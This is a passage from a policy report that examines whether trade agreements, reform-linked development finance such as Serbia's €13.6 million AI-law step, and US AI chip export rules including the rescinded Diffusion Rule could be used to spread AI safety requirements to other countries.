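Indonesia signed one day before the Court's ruling. Nine months later, its promises on data, news payments and source code are still not binding, and neither are Bangladesh's. Indonesia could have ratified its promises anyway if it considered them useful reforms without the tariff cut. Its delay suggests that the cut was the main attraction, although the United States has not ratified either and parliaments are often slow.

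The tariff advantage of signing has changed several times. Before the ruling, Indonesia's deal saved it 13 percentage points. From February to July every country faced the same 10 percent stopgap, so signing brought no advantage. In July the three Southeast Asian signatories gained a 2.5-point advantage over their neighbours, which would save $250 million a year in duty on $10 billion of exports. The November proposal would remove much of that advantage. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) lists the same 18 percent rate for Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia and Bangladesh as for Thailand, which has not signed a full agreement. Singapore, also without one, would pay 10 percent.

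Taiwan was confident because the most important concessions it had won, including favourable treatment for its chip companies, rested, according to Wester and Snedden, on a law that the ruling did not affect. The United States had assured Malaysia and Cambodia only that it would "consider" their deals when it used that law. Malaysia grew cautious, as one would expect when the reward weakens, but Cambodia said it would proceed. Cambodia is poorer and has fewer alternatives, and it may have wanted to secure Washington's goodwill before the next round of tariffs.

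Trump set Thailand's tariff rate at 36 percent in April 2025, and talks brought it down to 19 percent in return for large concessions, according to Lohatepanont (2026), in *Thailand and America Step Closer to a Trade Agreement*. The ruling then voided the tariff. Thailand still signed a joint statement with Trump on 17 November 2026, eight days before the new tariffs appeared, though lawyers have yet to prepare the full text (Xinhua's *U.S., Thailand sign statement to eliminate tariffs on U.S. exports* (2026)). A Thai spokesperson stressed that the United States is the country's largest export market. Governments seem to have treated the ruling as a temporary pause in the pressure.

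The threat never went away, so the ruling is a poor test of whether the commitments would survive without it. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Jordan, the half of the group not on the November list, may offer a better test. If they apply their digital clauses as fully as the five listed partners, the new tariffs can't be the main reason for compliance. The tariffs probably are the main reason if these countries let their commitments lapse while the listed partners ratify.

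For now, the deals' most likely effect on AI rules is to make officials more cautious in writing them. An official in Jakarta drafting a law on pre-sale inspection, for example, may quietly drop the inspection requirement after reading the clause Indonesia signed and seeing that the United States is about to decide Indonesia's tariff. This kind of influence would be very hard to measure, because there would be no breach, tariff or repealed law to record.

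### Agreements with gentler AI clauses

Some other digital trade agreements cover AI without forbidding much. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea later joined. Its article on AI requires members to try to promote ethical frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible AI, and to take account of international principles such as transparency and fairness. The treaty is binding, but on AI it binds members only to make an effort, so a member that published thoughtful guidelines and never enforced them would still comply.

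The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed its Digital Economy Framework Agreement on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that it is the group's first stand-alone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. It will take effect 180 days after signing, in May 2027. Members that are ready can start projects and let others join later, which suits a region where Singapore and Laos have very different resources. The first projects are likely to concern digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents, so AI doesn't seem to be an early priority. The AI rules may also require little of members, because a binding treaty can contain clauses that require only cooperation.

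The EU and Canada finished negotiating a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after they began. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) describes rules on data flows, electronic contracts, unwanted commercial messages and protection against deceptive sales practices. These rules would affect a company that used AI to write misleading advertisements, like any other advertiser, but they don't cover how it should build or test a model. Neither side is bound yet, because both still have to sign and approve the text.

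The widest of the four is the WTO's Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which sets common rules for digital trade among 67 WTO members. Switzerland is consulting on it until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*. Once in force, it will bind only the governments that accept it. The negotiators settled the text in 2024 without rules on source code or the free flow of data. The United States had wanted both, but the Biden administration withdrew its support in October 2023, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home. Two years later, the Trump administration's agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia included a source code ban that restricts only the partner country.

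None of these four offers a reward for adopting an AI safety law or sets a tariff for failing to adopt one, so they spread AI rules mainly by persuasion. Their advantage is that they leave governments free to go further. If Malaysia's deal with the United States takes effect, Malaysia will have less of that freedom than most of its ASEAN partners. If ASEAN agreed that its members should examine powerful models before release, Malaysia would have to reconcile that with its promise to the United States not to demand access as a condition of sale.

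## Can development finance buy more than a statute?

The external incentives model predicts that a lender will get more enforcement if it pays in instalments and, before each one, checks what the government has done. Serbia is now a test case for AI, because the EU has offered it €13.6 million for an AI law and the bodies to enforce it.

### How lenders attach rules to money

The World Bank's simplest method is the prior action, a reform that the borrower completes before the Bank's board approves the loan. The money then goes into the government's general budget. *World Bank Development Policy Operations* (2026), a dataset, lists 11,628 prior actions from fiscal years 2004 to 2024, about a third of them aimed at the central agencies that run a government's finances. A prior action gives a government a reason to pass a law by a certain date, but the Bank pays before anyone can see whether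 the new regulator works. The Bank can partly address this by planning a series of loans, so that a government that neglects the regulator after the first loan risks losing the second.

With disbursement targets, the lender approves the loan, then releases it in parts as the borrower reaches agreed results, which an outside body usually verifies. A target can be passing a law, but it can also be training a set number of inspectors or completing a set number of investigations.

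Project safeguards apply only to what the loan pays for. If a lender finances a digital identity system, it can require that system to protect people's data even where national law is weak. Another ministry can still buy facial recognition cameras with its own money without meeting those safeguards.

### Two digital identity loans

In February 2020 the World Bank approved a project to give Nigerians digital identity numbers. The Bank lent $115 million, and French and EU lenders added $315 million. The terms held back part of the money until Nigeria had a data protection law. Nigeria's parliament had already passed a bill in 2019, but the president did not sign it. A new president signed the Data Protection Act in June 2023, more than three years after the Bank approved the loan.

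The law has had some effect. Nigeria's data protection commission fined the broadcaster MultiChoice 766 million naira (about $500,000) in 2025, and it imposed a $32.8 million penalty on Meta, which the two sides later settled. But in June 2024 the campaign group Paradigm Initiative reported that a website was selling Nigerians' identity numbers for 100 naira each, less than ten US cents. The identity agency denied that anyone had breached its database. The loan may have helped get the law signed, though such a law already had supporters in Nigeria, and the country had regulated personal data since 2019. The commission's own ambition probably explains the fines better than the loan does.

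The Bank approved $350 million for Ethiopia's national digital ID in December 2023, four months before parliament passed the country's first general data protection law. The telecoms regulator became the supervisor. By approving the loan first, the Bank gave up the option of refusing it, though it could still use later payments as leverage.

On its digital blog, the World Bank credits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation with setting off the global wave of reforms. The Bank doesn't claim that its loans explain the spread of such laws.

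### A price for every reform

The EU's Reform and Growth Facility for the Western Balkans ties money to individual reforms more closely than most loans do. It offers six governments €2 billion in grants and €4 billion in cheap loans between 2024 and 2027, as part of the Growth Plan that prepares them for membership. Each government agreed a list of reform steps with the European Commission, and each step has a deadline and a value in euros. Twice a year the governments report their progress and request payment. At least half of the money goes to infrastructure projects, and the rest goes to national treasuries as loans, according to the European Commission's *Reform and Growth Facility for the Western Balkans*.

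The table's allocations and payments up to August 2026 come from WeBalkans' *Growth Plan for the Western Balkans* (2026). The totals for Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia come from The Brussels Times' *EU backs Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia with €338m for reforms* (2026) and include a further €338 million that the Commission released on 4 December.

| Country | Allocation (€ million) | Paid so far (€ million) | Share paid |
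| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montenegro | 383.5 | 170.1 | 44% |
| Albania | 922.1 | 398.5 | 43% |
| North Macedonia | 750.4 | 212.8 | 28% |
| Serbia | 1,586.4 | 167.5 | 11% |
| Kosovo | 882.6 | 61.8 | 7% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 976.6 | 0 | 0% |

Even these figures overstate what the slower governments have earned, because each country could draw an advance of 7 percent before completing any steps. Kosovo has received only its advance, and Serbia's advance makes up about two-thirds of what it has received.

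The Commission has withheld money over unmet conditions and a missed deadline. In January 2026 it found that Serbia had met three of the seven conditions in its first payment request, and it released a net €56.5 million. Serbia got nothing in the May round because it had not met the conditions (Kekic (2026), in *EU disburses Western Balkans funds, Serbia left out on unmet criteria*). Bosnia lost €108 million by submitting its reform list late, according to European Western Balkans (2025). In April Marta Kos, the EU commissioner for enlargement, warned that Bosnia could lose another €400 million (The New Union Post (2026)).

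Other countries gain from these failures. The New Union Post's *EU's Growth Plan to reallocate tens of millions by mid-2027* (2026) reports that Kos has confirmed increases of 15 percent for Montenegro and Albania and 10 percent for North Macedonia. This makes the threat more believable, because the frontrunners now benefit if the Commission carries it out.

The facility also addresses a weakness of EU accession, which is a reward the EU can't take back. Before each payment, the Commission checks that the government has not repealed or suspended a reform it was already paid for. According to a Commission source in CE Report's *EU links funding to reforms under Western Balkans Growth Plan*, ceasing to apply a reform effectively may also count as reversing it. The check has force only while payments remain, and the plan ends in 2027.

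### Serbia's €13.6 million AI law

Serbia's list includes an AI law "based on a high-risk approach", which parliament was supposed to adopt by December 2025, with the necessary enforcement structures in place. The step is worth €13,587,623, a little under 1 percent of Serbia's allocation. The civil society monitors of the Intersectoral Working Group reported that Serbia had neither adopted a law nor published a draft.

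The money did not keep the work going. Serbia agreed to the step in October 2024, when it already had a working group of 45 people, two of them from civil society. The group stopped meeting after a new government took office in April 2025. Officials announced a fresh start on 1 December, 30 days before the deadline. A missed step enters a grace period of 12 or 24 months. The shorter period would end in December 2026, the government's current target. The incentive seems to have worked mainly when the government was close to losing the payment.

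The €13.6 million doesn't go to the AI regulator, though it would be enough to run a 30-person agency costing €1.5 million a year for nine years. More than half of Serbia's allocation pays for infrastructure, and the treasury has to repay its share. The ministry drafting the law therefore does the work, while other parts of the government receive most of the benefit.

Payment also depends on conditions unrelated to AI. The facility requires every recipient to uphold democratic institutions and human rights, and the monitors judged that Serbia no longer did, citing police violence against protesters and irregularities at local elections. If the Commission agreed, Serbia could pass a perfect AI law and still receive nothing. A funder may be right to insist on this requirement, but it gives officials working on AI less reason to believe that the money will come.

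The condition doesn't define an enforcement structure. A neighbouring step on cybersecurity is more precise and requires an office with at least 20 employees and supervisory powers that is "performing supervisory checks". Serbia created a department with exactly 20 posts on 18 December 2025, less than two weeks before the deadline, and filled it with reassigned civil servants and contractors. By March 2026 the department had no inspection plan for the year, and no public document showed that it had checked anyone. The monitors still marked the step as achieved, which looks generous given its wording. The AI condition is vaguer, so it would be easier to satisfy in the same way.

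Haste may also make the law worse. In March 2026 Serbia exempted laws needed for EU accession from impact analysis and public consultation. An AI law rushed through before the grace period ends could therefore reach parliament without critics of the working draft having a formal chance to object.

The Growth Plan closes four weeks after the EU's own high-risk duties start. If Serbia adopts the EU's new start date, the Commission can pay for a law and an agency, but it will have almost no money left to offer by the time the agency has high-risk rules to enforce.

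### Montenegro's cybersecurity agency

Montenegro has earned a larger share of the money set aside for it than any other country in the plan, so it is a better test of what payment by steps can achieve. The think tank Institut Alternativa followed 26 of Montenegro's reforms up to the end of 2025. Its report, *Reform Agenda Update* (Sošić, 2026), describes good progress on formal requirements and uneven progress on making reforms work.

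Cybersecurity is the clearest example. Parliament passed an information security law based on the EU's cybersecurity directive in November 2024, a month before the deadline, and the Commission accepted the step. The law created a Cybersecurity Agency with powers to inspect important companies and public bodies. A year later, the agency had an acting director but too few staff, and the government had not published the list of organisations the agency was meant to supervise. Sošić searched the state's recruitment pages and found no advertisements for jobs at the agency.

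Some practical reforms did go well. Montenegro planned to put 57 public services online in 2025 and launched all 57. Many are simple, such as application forms for professional exams, but people can use them. The government's cyber incident team was also operating, and moved into the new agency in March 2026. Counting online forms is much easier than judging a regulator, and ministries rarely have a political reason to resist putting forms online.

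The Commission appears to have noticed the gaps, since it had released only 27 percent of the available money in the latest payment round Sošić covers. The country's finance ministry also judges steps more strictly than the rest of the government does in its reports to Brussels. That makes sense if the ministry expects the Commission to check, and it suggests that a threat to withhold payment can improve a government's own monitoring.

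The European Commission (2025) was more optimistic in November 2025, reporting "progress on about 85%" of the reform steps due that year across the region. That is far above the 18 percent that Serbia's monitors counted as achieved. The figures cover different countries and measure different things, since a draft law counts as progress long before anyone enforces it.

### What earlier loans achieved

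Researchers have studied loan conditions since the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expanded them in the 1980s. In a 2000 article, David Dollar and Jakob Svensson compared more than 200 World Bank adjustment programmes, about a third of which had failed. Domestic politics, such as whether the government was elected and how long it had been in power, predicted success fairly well, but the number of conditions and the effort the Bank put into preparing the loan did not. On this evidence, lenders should choose governments that are already willing to reform rather than expect loan conditions to make them willing.

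The IMF's record on structural conditions, which concern laws and institutions, is similar. Its Independent Evaluation Office reported in 2007 that borrowers had met only about half of these conditions on time in programmes from 1995 to 2004. Few of the conditions called for lasting institutional change, and meeting them was only weakly linked to later reform. In 2009 the IMF stopped requiring formal waivers when a borrower missed such a condition. A later IMF review judged about three-quarters of programmes from 2011 to 2017 at least partly successful, although that rating covers economic results as well as reforms.

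The World Bank responded to criticism by cutting the number of conditions, from more than 30 per loan in the 1990s to about a dozen by 2005, and by promising to keep only those critical to a programme's success. Eurodad, a network of debt campaigners, questions how much has changed. In *Flawed conditions*, it counted 506 conditions in 53 loans, or nearly ten each, after separating those that combined several demands. It found that the conditions reflected the Bank's own policy preferences.

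Lodewijk Smets and Stephen Knack reported more encouraging results for lenders in 2016. They found that the quality of a country's economic policy rose with the number of World Bank policy loans it had received, though each further loan added less, and that beyond some point extra conditions might do harm. But the Bank's own staff rated the policies, and they may have given credit for laws the Bank had asked for.

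*Looking Like a State* (2013), by Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, describes how a weak government can keep its funding and legitimacy by copying the laws and organisation charts of successful states, whether or not its agencies do the same work. The paper compares this to mimicry in biology, in which a harmless snake gains protection by looking like a poisonous one. This suits both sides, because the lender can report a completed reform and the government avoids a harder one.

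Andrews had earlier examined budget systems in 31 African countries. Their governments were better at preparing budgets than carrying them out, and better at passing laws than applying them. Reforms went further where a few finance ministry officials could make them than where many people across the government had to change their routines. Uganda is the best-known case. The monitoring group Global Integrity gave the country's anti-corruption laws 99 points out of 100 but found a huge gap between those laws and practice.

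Supervising AI requires many people to change how they work. An agency has to find the systems in use, and hospitals, welfare offices and employers have to document them. Andrews and colleagues would probably advise a lender to start with a problem that local officials already want to solve, try small changes and pay for improvement. In Serbia, that problem might be the automated system for checking welfare claims, introduced in 2022, which Amnesty International says has cut off people who needed support. A lender could pay when fewer people wrongly lose benefits, even if the AI agency is set up later.

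The argument has limits. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 also adopted laws under pressure, and their formal compliance mostly held up. Campaigners can also use a law that began as imitation, as they did with Serbia's data protection law in the dispute over Belgrade's cameras. A claim of mimicry is also hard to disprove, because a new agency that is slowly learning its job looks much like one that will never do it.

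### Money laundering rules and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) makes no loans, yet it has spread rules more widely than most lenders. Governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it publishes 40 recommendations on matters like identifying bank customers. Officials from other countries inspect each state, and since 2013 they have graded its laws separately from how well those laws work. The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until it completes a required plan, and it puts the worst cases on a blacklist.

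In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. For an economy the size of Serbia's, that would be around €6 billion, more than 400 times the payment for an AI law. Countries are often already in trouble when they are listed, so some of the fall may have other causes. An earlier study of payment messages between banks found a smaller effect: listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad. Another study found no general effect on bank lending.

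In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Much of the pressure came from banks, which treated customers from listed countries as a greater risk.

Even against money laundering, better laws have not reliably produced better practice. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, but it rated nearly all of those it had inspected as weak at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed nearly 4,000 firms in more than 180 countries to ask for help setting up anonymous companies. Almost half of the replies did not ask for proper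 identification. Firms in well-known tax havens did better than those in rich countries, which write most of the rules.

AI standards lack most of what makes the grey list powerful. Governments have no agreed set of AI rules to inspect against, and few could supply inspectors who know how to test a model. Above all, AI standards have no equivalent of the banks, which avoid grey-listed countries partly because their own regulators might punish them for a bad transaction. A company selling hiring software has no such reason to avoid a country with a weak AI regulator, and might even prefer such a country.

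A lender could copy the test emails more easily. It could send matched job applications through hiring systems in the borrower's country, complain to the regulator about any systems that discriminated, and make the next instalment depend on how the regulator handled the complaints. A government would find this much harder to fake than an organisation chart.

### Loans from China

A borrower that dislikes these conditions may be able to turn to Chinese state banks, which have financed telecoms networks, data centres and camera systems in many developing countries. In 2021 Senegal opened a government data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president ordered the state to move its data there from foreign servers.

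A rival lender makes a World Bank loan less valuable as a reward. AidData, a research lab that tracks Chinese finance, found that the average Chinese development loan charged 4.2 percent interest, compared with 1.1 percent for loans from Western governments and their allies. If those rates applied to two competing $100 million loans, the borrower would save about $3 million in the first year by accepting the cheaper one. It would weigh the conditions against that saving and the cheaper loan's longer repayment period, rather than against the full $100 million.

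The World Bank seems to have reacted to competition from China. Diego Hernandez (2017) studied the Bank's lending to African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that it attached 15 percent fewer conditions for every 1 percent increase in Chinese aid. The figures don't show which conditions the Bank dropped, so we can't tell whether they included digital rules.

Chinese loans have conditions too, though mostly of another kind. China's export-import bank usually requires the borrower to spend at least half of a concessional loan on Chinese goods and services. For *How China Lends* (2021), Anna Gelpern and colleagues read 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries. More than 90 percent of the contracts let the lender cancel the loan and demand repayment after a significant change in law or policy in either country. If a borrower banned the cameras bought with such a loan, the lender might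 argue that the ban was such a change.

That possibility could discourage a government from regulating AI, but the evidence for it is thin. Most of the contracts had nothing to do with digital technology, and the study examined what lenders are allowed to do, not how often they do it. None of this shows that Chinese lenders require borrowers to copy China's AI or data laws.

Nigeria has used both kinds of finance. In 2018 it agreed a $328 million Chinese loan for a national communications network, with Huawei as the supplier. Nigeria still passed the data protection law that the World Bank wanted and fined an American technology company.

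## Can access to AI chips be tied to safety conditions?

A supplier of AI chips can keep its influence over a buyer, because a data centre needs new chips whenever old ones fail or better ones come out, whereas a lender has little influence left after it pays the last instalment. The buyer also has few alternatives. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, but the US government claims authority over chips made anywhere with American technology.

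The United States can't take back chips that a buyer already has, so it can only threaten to withhold future deliveries. That threat matters only to countries that want a lot of chips. A government that rents computing power from an American cloud company and buys a few hundred chips for its universities has little to lose.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office, the US Commerce Department's export control agency published a detailed plan for attaching conditions to chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions that depended mainly on the buyer's location.

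Companies in 18 allied countries and territories, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Licence applications for China, Russia and other places under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule capped chip imports for about 120 countries in between. This middle tier included Kenya, Malaysia and Serbia, but also some EU members, such as Poland and Portugal.

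The caps were set in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when it launched in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the caps can also be expressed as a number of H100s.

| Route for a buyer in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Rough number of H100s | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | The buyer certifies that it is within the limit |
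| Ordinary licence | 790 million for the whole country up to the end of 2027 | 50,000 | A firm purchase order |
| Ordinary licence, after government assurances | Up to 1,580 million for the whole country | 100,000 | The government commits itself to protecting the chips |
| Approved national operator | 633 million per company in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Security standards and a review by US officials |

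A cloud company in Nairobi that wanted 60,000 H100s could not have bought them all without approved status, because the order alone would have exceeded Kenya's national cap. Approval would have let it buy them by the second quarter of 2025 without the purchase counting towards the cap. By 2027 it could have owned more than six times as many chips as all the country's ordinary licence holders together.

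Under another route, approved companies from allied countries could build data centres in middle-tier countries, but could put no more than 7 percent of their worldwide computing power in any one of them. Kenya might therefore have gained a large American data centre without any Kenyan company winning approval.

Most smaller states would have run out of money before they reached the cap. At roughly $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.5 billion, excluding the building and electricity. The offer of a higher cap could influence Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which want to host very large data centres, but it would have meant little to a government that could afford only 2,000 chips.

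### What an approved operator had to do

To get approval, an operator had to show who owned the data centre, who guarded the building, who protected the network and who could use the chips. It also had to disclose business ties with governments or military organisations in embargoed countries. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. Officials from several US departments reviewed each application. Approved operators had to keep following security guidelines.

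Some of the guidelines protected model weights. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company from an allied country could store such weights in a middle-tier data centre without a licence if it met the security measures. The controls did not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, or closed models less capable than the best open-weight model.

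The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two safety reasons for these controls. Someone who steals a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with weapons. Slowing the spread of the newest models and largest chip clusters would also give people time to understand the risks and develop "safety mitigations". But the rule didn't require anyone in the recipient country to test models during that time. It also didn't require developers to have safeguards, though it protected any they did have.

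### Two days before the deadline

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that American partners and allies had objected to the rule, as had chip companies. Poland, for instance, would have faced a cap that neighbouring Germany would not.

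The administration promised a replacement but at first issued only guidance. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents, on chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips. The older controls on China and certain other destinations stayed in place. Further guidance a year later confirmed that those controls also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026)).

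The cloud company in Nairobi could now buy as many chips as it could pay for, without meeting the security standards. Kenya's chance of getting the chips without any reform rose to almost 100 percent, so the condition gave it little incentive to reform, as the external incentives model predicts. A government that had spent the spring negotiating assurances to double its cap would no longer have needed them, because the cap was gone.

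### Deals with the Gulf and China

The administration then negotiated with the richest buyers one at a time. It agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

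The UAE got much better terms in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, import advanced chips without a licence. Other businesses can apply to join the list, and US officials consider how well they have complied with export controls.

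G42 and Core42 keep their place automatically only until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they have to apply again. This is a remarkable condition to place on a recipient country's leading AI company, and the rule includes no explanation for it. US officials can supervise an American company more easily, but the change would also turn a growing foreign business into an American one.

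The rule justifies the better terms by citing the UAE's export controls, its military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Few smaller states could offer anything comparable. The rule doesn't mention how the UAE tests or regulates AI models.

A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 sets conditions for selling certain chips to China. Before a shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the rule allows. The buyer must screen its remote users, and sales of each product to China can't exceed half of the amount sold to American customers. The United States was therefore willing to make independent testing a condition of export, although the required tests cover the chips and not AI models.

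### Selling the whole American package

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, encourages other countries to buy American AI. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. US officials then select packages and promote them to foreign buyers, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Selected groups get faster reviews of their export licences and priority access to federal credit (Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*).

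By July 2026 the programme had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). William Kimmitt, the official in charge, wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on "American technology, standards, and values" (International Trade Administration). Those standards could in principle include safety tests, and a foreign ministry choosing between packages might well welcome the results. The programme's closest requirement to a safety test is its cybersecurity layer, but a well-protected model can still give dangerous answers.

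Some trade agreements also cover chips indirectly. Malaysia's agreement commits it to align with American export controls, so it would help enforce the rules as well as follow them. Cambodia signed its agreement in October 2025, and the State Department lifted the arms embargo on Cambodia on 7 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) then took Cambodia out of the embargoed group from February, removing one of the most severe barriers to buying chips. The timing suggests that the trade deal helped, although the notice cites only the State Department's decision.

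### The rules in late 2026

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule arrived after 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It formally rescinds the earlier rule, including the controls on model weights, and notes that nobody enforced that rule.

The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries instead of buying them. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply companies headquartered in China, or in another embargoed country, with more than 12 million TPP of computing power (only about 760 H100s). Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get a licence.

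The United States now also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials see a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Buyers that are American or have an American parent company are exempt. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence to get chips for its data centre in Malaysia, while Microsoft doesn't. Malaysia promised in its trade agreement not to discriminate against American digital products, but the United States made no matching promise about Malaysian data centres.

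The new restriction covers Malaysia and Indonesia even though both had signed trade agreements with the United States. Other governments may conclude that cooperation with Washington won't protect their access to chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower export status. Import restrictions would put trade pressure on governments over how they handle chips.

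A company in Nairobi still needs no licence, as long as it isn't Chinese-owned and doesn't serve Chinese customers above the threshold. A local buyer in Saudi Arabia does need one, and so does a private company in the UAE that isn't on the approved list.

### What the conditions are for

The table groups the main conditions from the Diffusion Rule onwards by purpose. Several conditions serve more than one purpose and are listed under the one that best explains them.

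| Purpose | Conditions | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing diversion, mainly to China | Diffusion Rule: country caps, government assurances, operator checks, limits on where approved operators could build. Gulf: security and reporting duties, the UAE's approved list, the change of nationality for G42 and Core42. China: screening of users, tests of chips. Trade agreements: alignment with US export controls. November 2026: licences for remote access, licences for five countries, reports on sales to American-owned buyers there, penalties for tolerating evasion | 14 |
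| Protecting model weights | Diffusion Rule: export licences for weights, security measures where companies store them | 2 |
| Securing sales and supply for American companies | China: limits on sales that protect supply to American customers. AI Exports Program: complete American packages | 2 |
| Making models safer | None | 0 |

Splitting or combining these conditions differently would change the first three totals but not the last. None of the conditions requires anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, reduce a risk before release or report an accident. The two conditions on model weights came closest to doing so, but the US government no longer applies them.

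### How a safety condition could work

American officials already decide who may receive AI chips, and buyers already accept checks to get them. The same procedure could include a safety requirement. That requirement could also apply to the data centre's operator, which would make it easier for a smaller state to enforce. Kenya, for example, can inspect a data centre in Nairobi more easily than a developer in San Francisco.

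Suppose the United States licensed 40,000 chips for that building on two conditions. Before a customer trained a very large model there, the operator would have to obtain the customer's safety framework and testing plan and send copies to the Kenyan and American authorities. It would also have to report serious incidents. If it broke either condition, it would not get its next delivery of chips. The operator would already have some of the information it needed, because the November rule requires data centres to find out who their customers are and how much computing power they use.

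A condition set by Washington would also spare Malaysia the conflict with trade agreements that it would face if it demanded unpublished test results from American companies on its own. US officials could probably justify such a condition under existing law, which allows export controls for national security and foreign policy. The Diffusion Rule cited the danger that AI would help amateurs make biological and chemical weapons or support powerful cyberattacks. These dangers overlap with the risks that developers assess under the EU's Code of Practice. A duty to test for loss of human control would be harder, though not impossible, to justify on the same grounds.

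The operator's duty would cover only models trained or run on the exported chips, so it would not apply to a model that an American company trains and runs in Texas and offers to Kenyans over the internet.

### Why buyers might not accept it

A buyer who dislikes the condition could turn to Chinese chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use Huawei's AI chips in a national project, and the ministry withdrew the remarks a day later. The episode shows that a Chinese alternative was available and that a government hesitated to use it. American controls on chipmaking equipment also limit how many advanced chips China can produce and export. A duty to pass on documents would probably drive few buyers away, because it would cost much less than rebuilding a data centre around different chips and software, but a duty that stopped buyers from serving profitable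 customers might drive away more.

Open-weight models give states another way to avoid these conditions. A ministry that wants a chatbot for public services can download a model and run it on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. The ministry may never need a shipment large enough to be subject to conditions.

Training also needs less computing power as algorithms improve. At typical efficiency, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, and Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. Even 1,700 chips, the number a single buyer could have imported each year under the small-order exception, could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in under six months. A safety condition that applied only to very large orders would miss developers working at this scale. A lower limit would catch more of them, but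 also many hospitals, banks and universities that have no plans to train such a model.

### Whether Washington would want it

The United States is probably a bigger obstacle to safety conditions than the buyers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A safety condition would slow some sales and might prevent others, and American chip companies would object to it, as they did to the Diffusion Rule.

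Buyers may doubt a US threat to withhold chips over safety. They have good reason to believe threats about China, because the United States has restricted chip sales over concerns about China since 2022, under presidents of both parties. But it has never refused a chip licence because a country failed to make AI developers test their models. The terms for countries other than China have also changed so often that a government might expect a safety condition to disappear before its own parliament had passed the necessary law.

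The November rule is interim, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. A foreign government or safety organisation could submit a comment proposing a testing or reporting duty for large data centres. The bureau would have little reason to adopt such a duty unless it also helped keep chips away from China. Incident reports might help with that if they also covered stolen model weights and suspicious customers.

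## Can any of these levers carry frontier AI safety duties?

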